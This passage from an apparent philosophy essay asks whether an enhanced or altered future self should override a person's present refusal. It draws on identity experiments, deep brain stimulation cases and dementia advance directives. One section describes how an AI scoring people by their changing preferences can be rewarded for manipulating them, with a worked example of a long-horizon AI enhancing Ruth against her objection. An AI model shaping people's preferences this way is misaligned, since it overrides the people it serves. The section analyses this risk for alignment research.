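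A person's ranking might also change over time. If the present self always gets the most weight, her preferences will shift as new selves become the present one. Someone who pays for tickets to one musical in the morning and pays again in the afternoon to swap them for tickets to another has wasted money, and many economists would call that pattern irrational. Pettigrew disagrees because he thinks a person can change her mind rationally even if somebody could exploit the change. In a staged treatment, however, the partly altered Ruth would make the decisions after the first stage, and she might approve a second stage that the original Ruth would have rejected.

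Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, think that rules for choosing between a person's selves are arbitrary until we know what makes those selves one person. One rule lets the present self decide, and another lets the earliest self bind the rest. A majority rule would let 51 selves overrule 49, even if the 51 were foolish. Weighting the selves requires someone to judge which are mature and rational. They therefore want a theory of how a person persists over time before choosing a rule, though they concede that philosophers have not agreed on one.

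A theory of persistence would only partly help Ruth decide how much weight to give her successor's interests. If it showed that the successor was a different person, Ruth might treat those interests as she would a stranger's. If it showed that the successor was Ruth, the right weight could still be 0.5 or 3, because identity does not come in degrees and these weights do.

Even if the weighted average clearly favored enhancement, the clinic would not be entitled to act. The average is meant to help the present Ruth make up her own mind, and in Pettigrew's comparison she is in charge of the company. He also leaves her wide freedom to set the weights. The staff might persuade her that she had dismissed her successor too quickly, but they could seldom show that a low weight was irrational, let alone take the decision away from her on that ground.

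### No vote for a self that exists only in a model

If Ruth refuses, the later self will be the older Ruth, and if she accepts, it will be the successor. The extrapolated self in the clinic's computer would live neither life, so under Pettigrew's rule it has no utility to include in these averages.

There is also a practical reason not to give separate weight to a prediction of what the successor would want. The clinic would be counting the successor's outlook twice, and staff could count it a hundred times by running the model a hundred times. Predicting a real person's opinions more often does not give that person more influence over Ruth's life.

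Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, argues that someone who does not exist yet can have claims on a person now. A young athlete, for example, should get enough education to change course if her later self no longer cares about sport. Viganò argues that she has this duty because her future self will be an agent with her own principles to pursue. If Ruth refuses, her older self will be such an agent, and the refusal will not have harmed her health, education or freedom. But a self that is only predicted and will never exist cannot pursue any principles.

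The extrapolated self's judgment can still matter as evidence. In Pettigrew's model Ruth uses her own present beliefs about what will happen, and a reliable prediction should change them. Suppose the prediction leads her to believe that the older, unenhanced Ruth will value her life at 6 instead of 10, because the research she loves will have stalled. If the older Ruth has a weight of 0.9, the average value of refusing becomes (10 + 0.9 × 6)/1.9, or about 8.1. The weight the successor needs for enhancement to win falls from 3 to about 1.05. Enhancement still loses narrowly if no self can count for more than the present one, but Ruth would have good reason to think again.

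Evidence of this kind has to be about something specific. "You will be lonely at sixty" is about the older Ruth's life, so Ruth can compare it with what she knows about herself and her friends. She learns much less from "I would accept" alone.

### AI systems that can change preferences

An AI that advises people, or chooses what they read, may change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Pettigrew describes a human version of this problem in his work on autonomy. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man into adopting a child, though he is firmly against it. He comes to love the child and says he is glad of the campaign when he learns about it. The campaign therefore passes Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's proposed test, which lets officials steer people's choices if those people are better off by their own judgment. In *Nudging for changing selves*,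 Pettigrew (2022) returns to this test and to the worry, raised by Paul and Sunstein, that people may approve only because their values have changed.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the AI version of this problem mathematically. It treats a person's preferences as part of the situation that the AI acts on, so one action can change both the world and how the person scores it. Designers usually assume that preferences are a fixed rule for scoring outcomes, and the paper shows that methods built on this assumption can reward an AI for influencing people in ways they may not want.

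Suppose an AI scores each year by the preferences Ruth has in that year and tries to maximize the total. Leaving her alone scores 10 a year. Enhancing her scores 4 in the first year, while she still objects, and 12 in every later year. Over three years, leaving her alone scores higher, by 30 to 28. Over four years the options tie at 40, and over five enhancement scores higher, by 52 to 50. An AI that plans at least five years ahead will therefore enhance Ruth even if it has no wish to manipulate her, because her successor's contentment outweighs her objection in the total.

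Having the AI plan less far ahead would protect Ruth in this example, and Carroll and colleagues found that shorter horizons can partly reduce unwanted influence. But the AI would also miss harms and benefits that develop slowly, such as the benefits of an education. The same researchers compared eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences can change, and each either risked encouraging undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious. For example, judging everything by a person's original preferences would protect Ruth's refusal, but it would also hold a child to the tastes she had at eight.

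Proposals from 2025 and 2026 can be read as different ways of weighting a person's earlier and later preferences. Kanwal and Tran's test of reflective endorsement favors the preferences she ends up with, while Großmann's fixed target favors those she starts with. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the weight of a new preference depends on why she changed.

This last approach fits Harman's examples best, because the cause of the later gladness in them made it poor evidence. It is also the hardest to build into an AI, which would need to distinguish a change that Ruth reasoned her way into from one that the AI had caused. An AI that had to ask Ruth first, and stop if she said no, would not need to make that distinction for an open offer like the clinic's. That rule would help much less if the AI gradually changed her preferences before it asked.

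## Experiments on who counts as the same person

Ruth's sister says the enhanced successor would not be Ruth, and the clinic's staff say she would. Psychologists have put similar questions to thousands of people, usually by describing someone who changes and asking whether he is still the same person. These surveys can show which changes make people say "that's not her anymore", and may show whether people are really talking about identity when they say it, but they can't settle which theory of identity is true.

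### Moral character, memory and intellect

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies with American participants. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who receives new brain tissue after a car accident. In one version he thinks and acts as he did before. In the others he loses his ability to recognize objects, his memories, all his desires, or his moral conscience. Each participant read one version and rated the statement that the patient "is still Jim" from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged, 2.7 when he could not recognize objects, and 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires. It was 4.8 when he had lost his conscience, the only version in which the average fell on the "not Jim" side of the midpoint.

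In the second study, 209 people considered pills that each removed a single trait without affecting the rest of the mind. They rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0% to 100%. Ratings averaged about 61% for moral traits, 52% for personality traits, and near 40% for each of desires, memories and perception. Ratings also varied widely within these categories. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53%, compared with 22% for memories of commuting to work. Losing the ability to recognize loved ones scored 69%, compared with 19% for celebrities, although the two deficits are of the same kind. Ruth's successor would still recognize her friends but would care little about them, which is the sort of loss participants seem to have minded.

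Changes in intellect mattered less. In another of the studies, 118 people imagined a reincarnation that preserved someone's true self, and chose which of two traits was more likely to survive it. They picked honesty in 89% of the trials that offered it, and being smart in 38%. In the last study, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years. Moral changes in the friend averaged 62%, and changes in basic cognition, such as attention and planning, averaged 38%. Becoming better at multitasking, one of the few cognitive improvements on the list, scored 32%.

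These results suggest that most people would not think Ruth had become someone else just because she was cleverer. But nobody in these studies rated an intellect beyond the human range, and the pills altered one trait at a time. Agar's worry is that a vast increase in ability would change what Ruth cares about. In *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept*, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2016) propose a rival explanation of how people judge identity, in which a trait matters more if people think it is causally connected to many other traits. This makes Agar's worry more relevant, because people might see a huge change in intellect as very disruptive if it would affect so much else.

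Taylor, Kalbach and Rose also doubt that people judge identity by morality. They described Stanley, a skilled hacker with a bad character who is injured in an accident, and varied whether he kept his character and whether he kept his purpose in life. Across three studies, they concluded that purpose directly affected judgments of identity and morality did not. If they are right, people deciding whether the successor is Ruth may care more about whether she carries on Ruth's work than whether she is kind.

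### Relatives of people with dementia

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied changes in real people rather than in invented characters like Jim and Stanley. They surveyed 248 people recruited through online support groups, about three-quarters of them the patient's spouse or partner. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and honesty. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement, and served as a comparison group.

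The relatives rated the patient's symptoms and changes in character, and answered four questions about identity, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating of how far the patient was "still the same person underneath" was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases had impaired daily life to a similar degree, so general severity does not explain the difference.

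In a statistical model that held the other symptoms constant, an increase of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. The figure for language problems was 0.15. Memory loss had no measurable effect, and neither did changes in a group of personality traits that included intelligence, curiosity and creativity.

The finding about memory is tentative. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, moral change was again the only reliable predictor. The estimate for memory loss was 0.28, which is not negligible, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from zero. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe ordinary ideas of identity as emphasizing morality as well as memory. Still, the survey gives little support to the idea, which a reader might take from Agar on memory, that other people would stop seeing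 Ruth in her successor mainly because of what the successor forgets.

Each relative also rated both the moral change and the identity change, at a single time. A woman whose husband has become cruel may call him a stranger because she is hurt, and she may then rate all his moral traits more harshly. Since these diseases make people worse, the survey can't show how relatives would judge someone who had changed just as much for the better.

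### Change for the better and for the worse

In 1848, a railroad worker named Phineas Gage survived an iron rod being driven through his brain. He reportedly became so much crueler that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) asked whether they would have said this if he had become kinder. Half of the 140 online participants read about a kind Phineas who became cruel after the accident, and the other half read about a cruel Phineas who became kind.

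Participants then read about two men, Art, who thought that Phineas had changed but was still the same person, and Bart, who thought that Phineas had died and that a different person now existed. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Art) to 7 (strong agreement with Bart), the average was 2.61 when Phineas improved and 3.26 when he got worse. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so participants on average leaned towards Art's view even when Phineas became cruel. But they were more inclined to see him as a different person when he had changed for the worse, although the two changes were equally large.

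Tobia's second experiment used Parfit's story of the Russian nobleman. Another 140 people read either Parfit's version or one in which the young man opposes socialism, makes his wife promise to help keep the land from the peasants, and later wants to give it away. The average rating was 3.63 for the socialist who lost his ideals and 2.85 for the landowner who became generous, with lower ratings meaning that he was more the same person. Again, participants were more inclined to see the older man as the same person when he had improved.

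*Investigating the Moral Self*, however, reports a 2016 finding by Prinz and Nichols that moral change, whether positive or negative, disrupts identity more than memory loss does. So people seem to respond both to which trait has changed and to whether they like the result.

### Expecting and wanting to change

Ruth has to judge her own future, and people might judge themselves more leniently or more strictly than they judge others. Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, asked 292 online participants to imagine changes to 40 of their own characteristics. Some imagined each characteristic improving, some imagined it worsening, and the rest imagined an unspecified change. They rated the result from 0 ("I will really be myself") to 100 ("not at all"). The average rating was 27 for improvement, 50 for worsening and 44 for unspecified change. Unspecified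 changes to morality scored 63, and those to memories scored 26.

Expectations also affected the ratings. In a second study, 299 people picked traits that they expected to improve, stay the same or get worse. They rated the disruption at 72 if a trait they had expected to stay the same got worse, but at only 39 if they had expected it to get worse. Improvement was also more disruptive when it was unexpected, with a rating of 43 for a trait they had expected to get worse and 19 for one they had expected to improve.

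By this measure, Ruth's colleague Tom, who has booked the procedure, would probably feel more like the same person afterwards than Ruth would. Agar thought expecting the change also gives Tom's successor some authority over his present choices. But a sense of continuity that depends on expectation is a poor basis for authority, because the clinic could strengthen it just by convincing people that the change was coming.

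A third study, with 310 people, is more awkward for Ruth. Participants chose a trait they wanted to keep as it was and rated how much different outcomes would disrupt their sense of being themselves. They rated the disruption at 14 if the trait stayed the same, 74 if it got worse and 18 if it improved, so an improvement they had not wanted was hardly more disruptive than no change. Two further studies found similar effects of expectations and wishes after allowing for how good each trait already was.

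The researchers told participants which changes were improvements, but Ruth and the clinic disagree about exactly that, so the results give the staff little reason to conclude that her fear of losing herself is exaggerated. The 40 characteristics included intelligence and friendships. The procedure would improve Ruth's intelligence and, by her standards, ruin her friendships, but no participant rated a change that did both.

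### Traits people would rather not enhance

People may also refuse a change that they consider an improvement. *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their own traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration.

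Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the 19 traits in the order participants ranked them. Empathy and kindness came highest, reflexes and rote memory came lowest, and math ability and concentration were also in the lower half. When people explained their reluctance, they most often mentioned authenticity. Ruth would be unusual if her only reason for refusing were to keep her present powers of calculation. Her concern for how she would feel about her friends is much closer to what made other people hesitate.

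A change in advertising slogan was enough to weaken this reluctance. Riis and colleagues found that people became more interested in enhancing a fundamental trait when the slogan presented the drug as enabling rather than enhancing who they were. With that wording, they no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental traits. Ruth's clinic could therefore get more acceptances by rewriting its brochure. If its model predicts what she would answer after a year of reading, the staff should check whether a predicted yes depends on such wording.

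How morally acceptable participants found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. Ruth could likewise think that Tom is entitled to the procedure and still refuse it for herself.

### Saving for a later self

Parfit thought it could be rational to care less about a future self one is less connected to. Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, tested whether people behave this way. They approached 141 college students a week or two before graduation. Some students read that graduation radically changes a person's core identity, and the others read that identity stays stable. All of them then chose between a $120 gift certificate the following week and certificates of various values a year later, knowing that one participant would win a prize based on these choices. On average, students who had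 read about change wanted an extra $67 to wait, and those who had read about stability wanted an extra $51.

Bartels and Urminsky repeated the experiment with 118 young adults to test whether people who had read about change were less patient just because they were less sure what they would want in a year. They let some participants put off choosing the store until the certificate became usable. This option made people more willing to wait, but those who had read about change were still less patient than the others.

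In a third study, 97 undergraduates judged how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their identity would stay the same over the next year. Those asked about ten found the task harder and rated themselves as slightly less connected to their future selves, averaging 4.29 on a six-point scale compared with 4.71 for the others. They also chose to buy a laptop almost two months sooner, although waiting would have made it cheaper.

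The sums were small and the delays short, and an earlier study by Shane Frederick found no correlation between people's sense of connectedness and their patience. The third experiment also shows how unstable that sense is. Whether someone asks Ruth for two reasons or ten can't affect how many of her values will last until next year. If she used her feeling of connectedness to set her successor's weight in Pettigrew's average, the staff could raise that weight by asking an easier question.

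### Identity or similarity

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that research of this kind confuses identity with similarity, a criticism that *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* tries to answer. When a participant says that a pill would change someone by 60%, she may mean only that he would become very unlike his old self, since numerical identity does not come in percentages. *One—But Not the Same* argues that philosophers are asking about numerical identity when they ask whether someone could survive death or a radical change of personality. Ratings of similarity would not answer those questions.

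The objection is strong against the pill study, in which the top of the scale meant "completely different now", and against Molouki and Bartels's question about being "myself", which they did not present as a measure of numerical identity. It is weaker against Tobia's study, because Bart explicitly says that one person has died and another exists. Some participants may still have sided with Bart as a dramatic way of saying that Phineas had become awful. Tobia considers this possibility and compares it to saying "I am not myself today".

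Urminsky and Bartels suggest that people use a third idea, personal continuity, distinct from both all-or-nothing identity and a count of shared features. This may best describe what the relatives of dementia patients were rating, since a wife can know that she is still married to the same man and yet feel that she has lost him.

### When approval comes first

Suppose the clinic surveys 1,000 people and 800 say that the successor would still be Ruth. The staff could then argue that the successor's approval of the procedure should count as Ruth's own. But if people called the successor Ruth because they admired her brilliant new mind, the argument would be circular. The staff would be justifying the change with a judgment of identity that came from people's approval of the change. The survey would support the staff only by showing that many people like the idea of enhancement.

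The same goes for Ruth's sister. If her main reason for saying that the successor won't be Ruth is that she dislikes what Ruth would become, her claim about identity adds nothing to that dislike. She would do better to say directly that the successor would neglect Ruth's friends.

Approval of a change probably doesn't fully explain whether people see the changed person as the same. In Tobia's first experiment, the direction of change moved the average rating by only 0.65 points on a seven-point scale. The kind of trait that changes may have a stronger effect, and perhaps so does the changed person's own attitude. According to The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, the philosopher Jennifer Rowe wondered whether people would be more willing to call the new Gage the same man if he consciously embraced his new character.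 If so, a successor's delight in her new mind could make her seem more like Ruth, but that delight wouldn't show that she is Ruth if the procedure was designed to produce it.

People may not be making a mistake, because identity may be partly a matter of value. Tobia leaves this possibility open. Knobe's *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* connects Tobia's experiment with concepts that have both a descriptive and an evaluative side, perhaps including "scientist". A man who runs experiments all day but does not care whether his results are true is a scientist in the descriptive sense but not in the evaluative one. Similarly, the cruel Gage might still be Gage in only one of these senses. A review by Strohminger and colleagues (2017) found that people in different cultures see the "true self" as moral and good, which would explain why they see someone who improves as becoming who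 she really was.

If that is right, the clinic still has to say whose values determine whether the successor is better. A woman who has stopped caring about her friends has become worse by Ruth's values, and so may not be Ruth, but by her own values she has improved and is Ruth. To choose between these standards, the staff must decide whose values have authority, which is the question they had hoped to settle by appealing to identity.

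An evaluative account of numerical identity also has odd results when a change is reversed. Tobia discusses the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes Charlie Gordon, a man with a mental disability, highly intelligent before he declines. Readers may see the brilliant Charlie as the same man and his decline as a kind of death, although Charlie at the end closely resembles Charlie at the beginning. If Ruth had the procedure and the clinic later undid it, this way of thinking could imply that the successor was Ruth but the restored woman was someone else, even if she had all of Ruth's memories and values and went straight back to her friends.

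One can avoid this by distinguishing evaluative identity from numerical identity. Tobia suggests that the changed Gage might not be the same person in one sense and still be the same legal person, who owns Gage's house and owes his taxes. But then the staff would need to explain which kind of identity, if any, lets a successor's wishes override Ruth's.

### What people were not asked

None of the experiments described here directly tested whether people think a changed self's wishes should prevail over the earlier self's. Tobia's experiment on the Russian came closest. Participants used a scale to side with Art, who held that the older man was the same person and could therefore release his wife from her promise, or with Bart, who held that he was a different person and could not. A participant who thought that he was the same man but that the promise still bound his wife had no way to say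 so. Because the scale combined identity and authority, the result cannot show what people think about authority alone.

In *Psychological connectedness and intertemporal choice*, Bartels and Rips (2010) asked participants to make decisions for characters who would undergo a large, life-changing event. Participants preferred to give the characters benefits before the event rather than after it. This suggests that people favor the earlier self when they hand out benefits. It does not show that they would let either self decide for the other, because the participants made the decisions themselves.

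A better test for Ruth's case would ask separately whether the successor would be Ruth and whether the clinic may go ahead. Some participants would read that Ruth had agreed and others that she had refused, and the successor would be more likable in some versions than in others. Many people might well answer that the successor would be Ruth and that the clinic must not go ahead if she refused. They already accept that a patient who refuses a knee operation would be the same person with a better knee, and that the surgeon must not operate.

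## Medical cases in which two states of one patient disagree

The surgeon who leaves that knee alone is following the usual rule of medical ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that doctors must ultimately defer to patients who have enough mental capacity to make the decision in question. In England and Wales, a patient has that capacity if she can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. The rule is harder to apply when a patient wants one thing in one state and something else in another. In these cases doctors sometimes set aside what the patient wants at the time, so Ruth's clinic might look to them for a precedent.

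### A choice between two settings

Deep brain stimulation, in which a device in the chest sends a current through electrodes in the brain, can relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who had begun the treatment three years earlier. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make his own decisions. A mood stabilizer did not help. When the doctors adjusted the current, his mood and judgment returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that gave him both a clear mind and reasonable movement.

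That left two options. He could live in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. The doctors went by what he said without stimulation, because they judged him competent in that state. He chose the psychiatric ward, and they arranged his legal commitment.

To justify asking him in that state, the doctors needed to show only that he could make the decision in it, not that it revealed his true self. Other patients are competent only when the stimulator is on. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes a hypothetical woman with epilepsy whose seizures stop her from weighing complex information unless her stimulator is running. Her doctors should therefore ask her while it is on.

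The man's competence does not prove that he chose well. Someone who cannot get out of bed may be so desperate to move that he underrates what he will lose. But he knew much more about his alternative than Ruth knows about hers. He had already lived with the mania and could probably remember it, since stimulation of most brain areas is not known to affect memory.

He was also competent when he chose a life without competence. If a competent man may give up much of his judgment to be able to move, it seems a competent woman may turn down a greater intellect to keep her friends. The clinic's staff could reply that he had only bad options. That makes his choice easier to understand, but it does not explain why he had the right to make it.

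### When the patient is competent in both states

The man's doctors could go by capacity because he had it in only one state. Meier and D'Sa also discuss patients who are competent whether the stimulator is on or off, but choose differently in each state. In their invented example, a woman with Parkinson's disease also has bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, her mood is low, and she prefers a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer. With it off, she feels more confident and prefers a harder operation to remove the cancer. She understands both operations in both states.

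Meier and D'Sa describe five ways to proceed. Doctors could follow the choice the patient makes in her usual state, her latest choice or her earliest one. They could record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other. Or they could change the treatments on offer until she picks the same one in both states. Each method has drawbacks. Following the earliest choice would require a change in the law, because a competent patient can normally revise her decisions. Showing her the recorded reasons may help her understand the choice, but if she still chooses differently in each state, she has no neutral state from which to decide.

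Stimulation can affect how many factors patients consider, how closely they examine them and how fast they think. Yet none of the five methods is to follow the choice a patient makes in whichever state she reasons better. Meier and D'Sa also insist that doctors may only offer a competent patient a change of setting. If she declines, she keeps her right to choose her treatment.

Ruth's clinic could use recorded reasons too, by giving her a written account of why the extrapolated self says yes. She might find in it a consideration she had missed. But unlike the woman with cancer, who can recognize both sets of reasons as her own and return to either state within hours, Ruth has never held the extrapolated self's reasons and may not be able to understand some of them.

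Suppose the enhancement could be switched on and off, and the clinic offered Ruth a week's trial. The offer would be more attractive, but someone would have to decide whether to end the trial. If the clinic followed the patient's latest choice, the successor could cancel the return to Ruth's usual state. If it followed the choice Ruth made in her usual state, it would have to switch the enhancement off even if the successor objected. Ruth could reasonably refuse a trial until the clinic told her which rule it would follow.

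### How often stimulation changes people

Philosophers have written a great deal about the manic patient and a few similar patients. Critics complain that this large debate rests on so few cases and could frighten people away from a useful treatment. Defenders answer that few studies have asked patients directly about such changes.

Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, reviewed the research and found very little evidence that basic traits, such as extraversion, change after stimulation. But most of the studies were too small to detect modest changes, and only one was a randomized trial. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it, which doctors often reduce after the operation, can also alter mood and motivation, which makes the effects of stimulation difficult to isolate.

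In a later study, *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues asked patients at the Cleveland Clinic before surgery to name three characteristics they were afraid of losing. They followed 49 of these patients and their care partners for a year. On average, both groups thought the patients showed these characteristics more after surgery than before. Four patients reported a meaningful loss in at least one characteristic, and 23 reported only meaningful gains. The study had no comparison group, but because patients named the characteristics beforehand, they could not replace them with ones they came to value later.

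*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025) reports a gloomier result from 17 patients who looked back, typically after four years. Twelve thought they had become less outgoing, and 14 relatives thought the patients had become more emotionally unstable. Memory and the progress of the disease may explain some of this. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, but relatives were more inclined to report the opposite. Ruth's successor might likewise be a poor judge of how well she treated Ruth's friends, so the clinic would have to ask the friends too.

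This evidence suggests that dramatic changes like the manic patient's are uncommon, but nobody has a reliable figure for milder ones. Leentjens, who led the original report, later returned to the case with two colleagues. In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) argue that stimulation may change someone's narrative identity but does not turn him into another individual. People also have to revise their sense of who they are after a divorce or the death of a spouse. They think the ethical question is whether patients find the change disruptive or liberating. That is a sensible question for most patients, but a manic patient may find the change liberating while he ruins himself.

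### Margo's happiness and her directive

The manic patient's doctors could restore his judgment and ask him, but nobody could do that for Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, got to know. She read mysteries, but her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and she painted the same picture again and again. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts that Firlik nevertheless thought her "one of the happiest people I have known".

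The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo in *Life's Dominion* (1993) and imagined that, while still competent, she had signed an advance directive, a document giving instructions for her care in case she lost capacity. It allows only palliative treatment if she develops dementia, because she had thought such a life would lack what makes life worthwhile. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure.

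Dworkin thought respect for Margo requires following the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a song, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Someone who has always valued independence may think that years of helplessness would spoil her life, however pleasant they felt. Margo can no longer form such judgments, but Dworkin held that the ones she made earlier still determine what is good for her. He also argued that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. Margo has lost that ability, so on his view only her earlier decision can express her autonomy. He admitted that people might find it unforgivable to let a happy woman die, but said treating her would still violate her autonomy.

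Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, sided with the present patient in a 1995 reply. She argued that many people take life more or less a day at a time and do not try to give it an overall shape. People who sign directives may also know little about dementia and expect it to be worse than it will be for them. A competent patient who discovers such a mistake can change her mind, but Margo cannot. Dresser thought doctors should attend to the pleasures and pains Margo has now. *Remaining True to Ourselves* presents a blunt version of this position, on which it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairment.

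Agnieszka Jaworska accepted much of Dworkin's framework but denied that dementia always removes critical interests. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she argues that the important ability is valuing, which is more than wanting. Someone who values her friendships thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about them, and she can give some reason for caring. Valuing does not require remembering one's whole life or conceiving of it as a whole. One of Jaworska's examples is a patient who took pride in helping with a psychologist's research and regarded other activities at his day center as mere filler. If he had signed a directive like Margo's, his present values would count against following it.

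Firlik's description does not make clear whether Margo still values anything in this sense. If she only enjoys things, Jaworska's argument protects her less than Dresser's does. Dresser's point about ignorance seems strong either way, because the earlier Margo could judge how she wanted her life to go but was guessing about how dementia would feel.

The clinic could use this point against Ruth, since she may be as wrong about life with an enhanced mind as Margo was about life with dementia, and her successor might be very happy. But the happy Margo already exists, and she will die if her doctors follow the directive. Ruth's successor does not exist yet, so no one dies if Ruth refuses enhancement.

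### Whether the directive's author is someone else

A different objection is that Margo did not write the directive. If identity requires psychological continuity, and dementia has destroyed that continuity, then the woman who wrote the directive no longer exists, and her instruction to let the patient die would concern someone else.

White (2020), in *Personal Identity and Self-Regarding Choice in Medical Ethics*, describes the response of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who hold that identity requires fairly little continuity, so a patient with moderate dementia is still the person who signed the directive. Only very severe brain damage ends that identity, and then there may be no new person whom following the directive would wrong. They also hold that the signer can have interests that outlast her. People care what happens to their bodies and families after they die, which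 is why we respect their wills, and they can care in the same way about what happens after they permanently lose consciousness. Buchanan and Brock would still weigh these surviving interests against any pleasure or pain the patient can feel.

DeGrazia's biological view avoids the objection more directly. The same organism signed the directive and is now in the hospital bed, so the author and the patient are one individual. But according to White, DeGrazia does not think this decides practical questions, which still depend on psychological links.

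Buchanan and Brock describe a patient whose directive forbids all life-sustaining treatment, including antibiotics, if she loses cognitive function. A stroke leaves her with a moderate mental disability, but she is happy and wants to live. Then she gets pneumonia. On both their view and DeGrazia's, she is the same person who signed the directive, yet it still seems wrong to let her die.

White explains this reaction using the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's three reasons for valuing our own choices. First, people usually know best what will satisfy them. Second, their choices express what they care about, as when someone picks her husband's present herself. Third, adults find it demeaning when others deny them decisions that adults normally make. The first two reasons are weaker when a choice affects a later self with different values. Before her stroke, the patient could not easily know what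 would satisfy her afterwards, and her directive now expresses values she may have lost. The third reason can still apply, but only if the patient is the same person who signed the directive.

All three reasons support Ruth's refusal, because she is deciding for an older self who will probably share many of her values. If she accepted, the first two reasons would be weaker, because she would be choosing for a successor whose tastes she cannot predict.

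Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, makes a similar objection to McMahan. He imagines a woman who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work and thinks living with dementia would be horribly degrading. McMahan would follow her directive out of respect for the long, unified life she led before. Ott replies that McMahan himself ties concern for a future self to the strength of the relation, so if dementia weakens that relation, it must also weaken the directive's authority. McMahan could answer that the directive protects the earlier life from a bad ending rather than serving the later patient. That answer is easier to accept when the later patient is miserable than when she is enjoying herself.

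### A written request and a patient who resisted

Dworkin invented Margo's directive, but a Dutch doctor had to act on a real one. In 2012 a woman with Alzheimer's disease signed a request for euthanasia, to apply when she could no longer live at home with her husband. She did not want to go into a home for people with dementia. She revised the request in 2015, and the new wording suggested she expected to choose the moment herself.

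She entered a nursing home in early 2016. There she often said that she wanted to die, but also that it was not yet time. The doctor concluded that she no longer understood what euthanasia meant. That April, the doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman tried to get up during the lethal procedure, and her family held her while the doctor finished it.

Prosecutors charged the doctor, and a court in The Hague found in 2019 that she had committed no crime. It held that she did not have to check whether her patient still wanted to die, because the patient could no longer form a considered wish about it. On April 21, 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld this outcome and annulled a disciplinary warning against the doctor.

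The Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may act on an earlier written request for euthanasia from a patient with advanced dementia who can no longer express her will. The request must specifically cover that situation. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, there must be no reasonable alternative, and the doctor must consult at least one independent colleague. Doctors may interpret an unclear request using what else they know about the patient's intentions. They must also consider whether her present behavior or remarks show that her situation is not the one she had in mind.

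Later that year, the committees that review euthanasia in the Netherlands revised their guidance to match. Doctors may sedate such a patient beforehand if she might become agitated, and they need not agree on a time and method with someone who cannot understand the discussion. Such cases remain rare, and the committees recorded fewer than ten in 2023, out of about 9,000 reports of euthanasia.

Belgium has a stricter rule, which requires a patient to be competent both when she requests euthanasia and when a doctor carries it out (Demuynck 2026, *Hoe bepaal je of iemand wilsbekwaam is?*). This protects her from a request she no longer understands, but it can also push someone with early dementia to die sooner than she would like, while she still qualifies. A posthumous open letter from Lode Deconinck had revived the Belgian debate shortly before Demuynck's report in March 2026.

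The Dutch ruling gives an earlier self considerable authority but does not let her decide alone, because it also requires unbearable suffering. A contented patient like Margo would not meet that requirement, whatever she had once written. The woman's attempt to get up is also troubling, even if she did not understand what was happening. It may have been only a reflex or a reaction to the needle, but the family and the doctor could not ask her what it meant, whereas Ruth can explain exactly what she is refusing and why.

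### Agreements that bind an ill self

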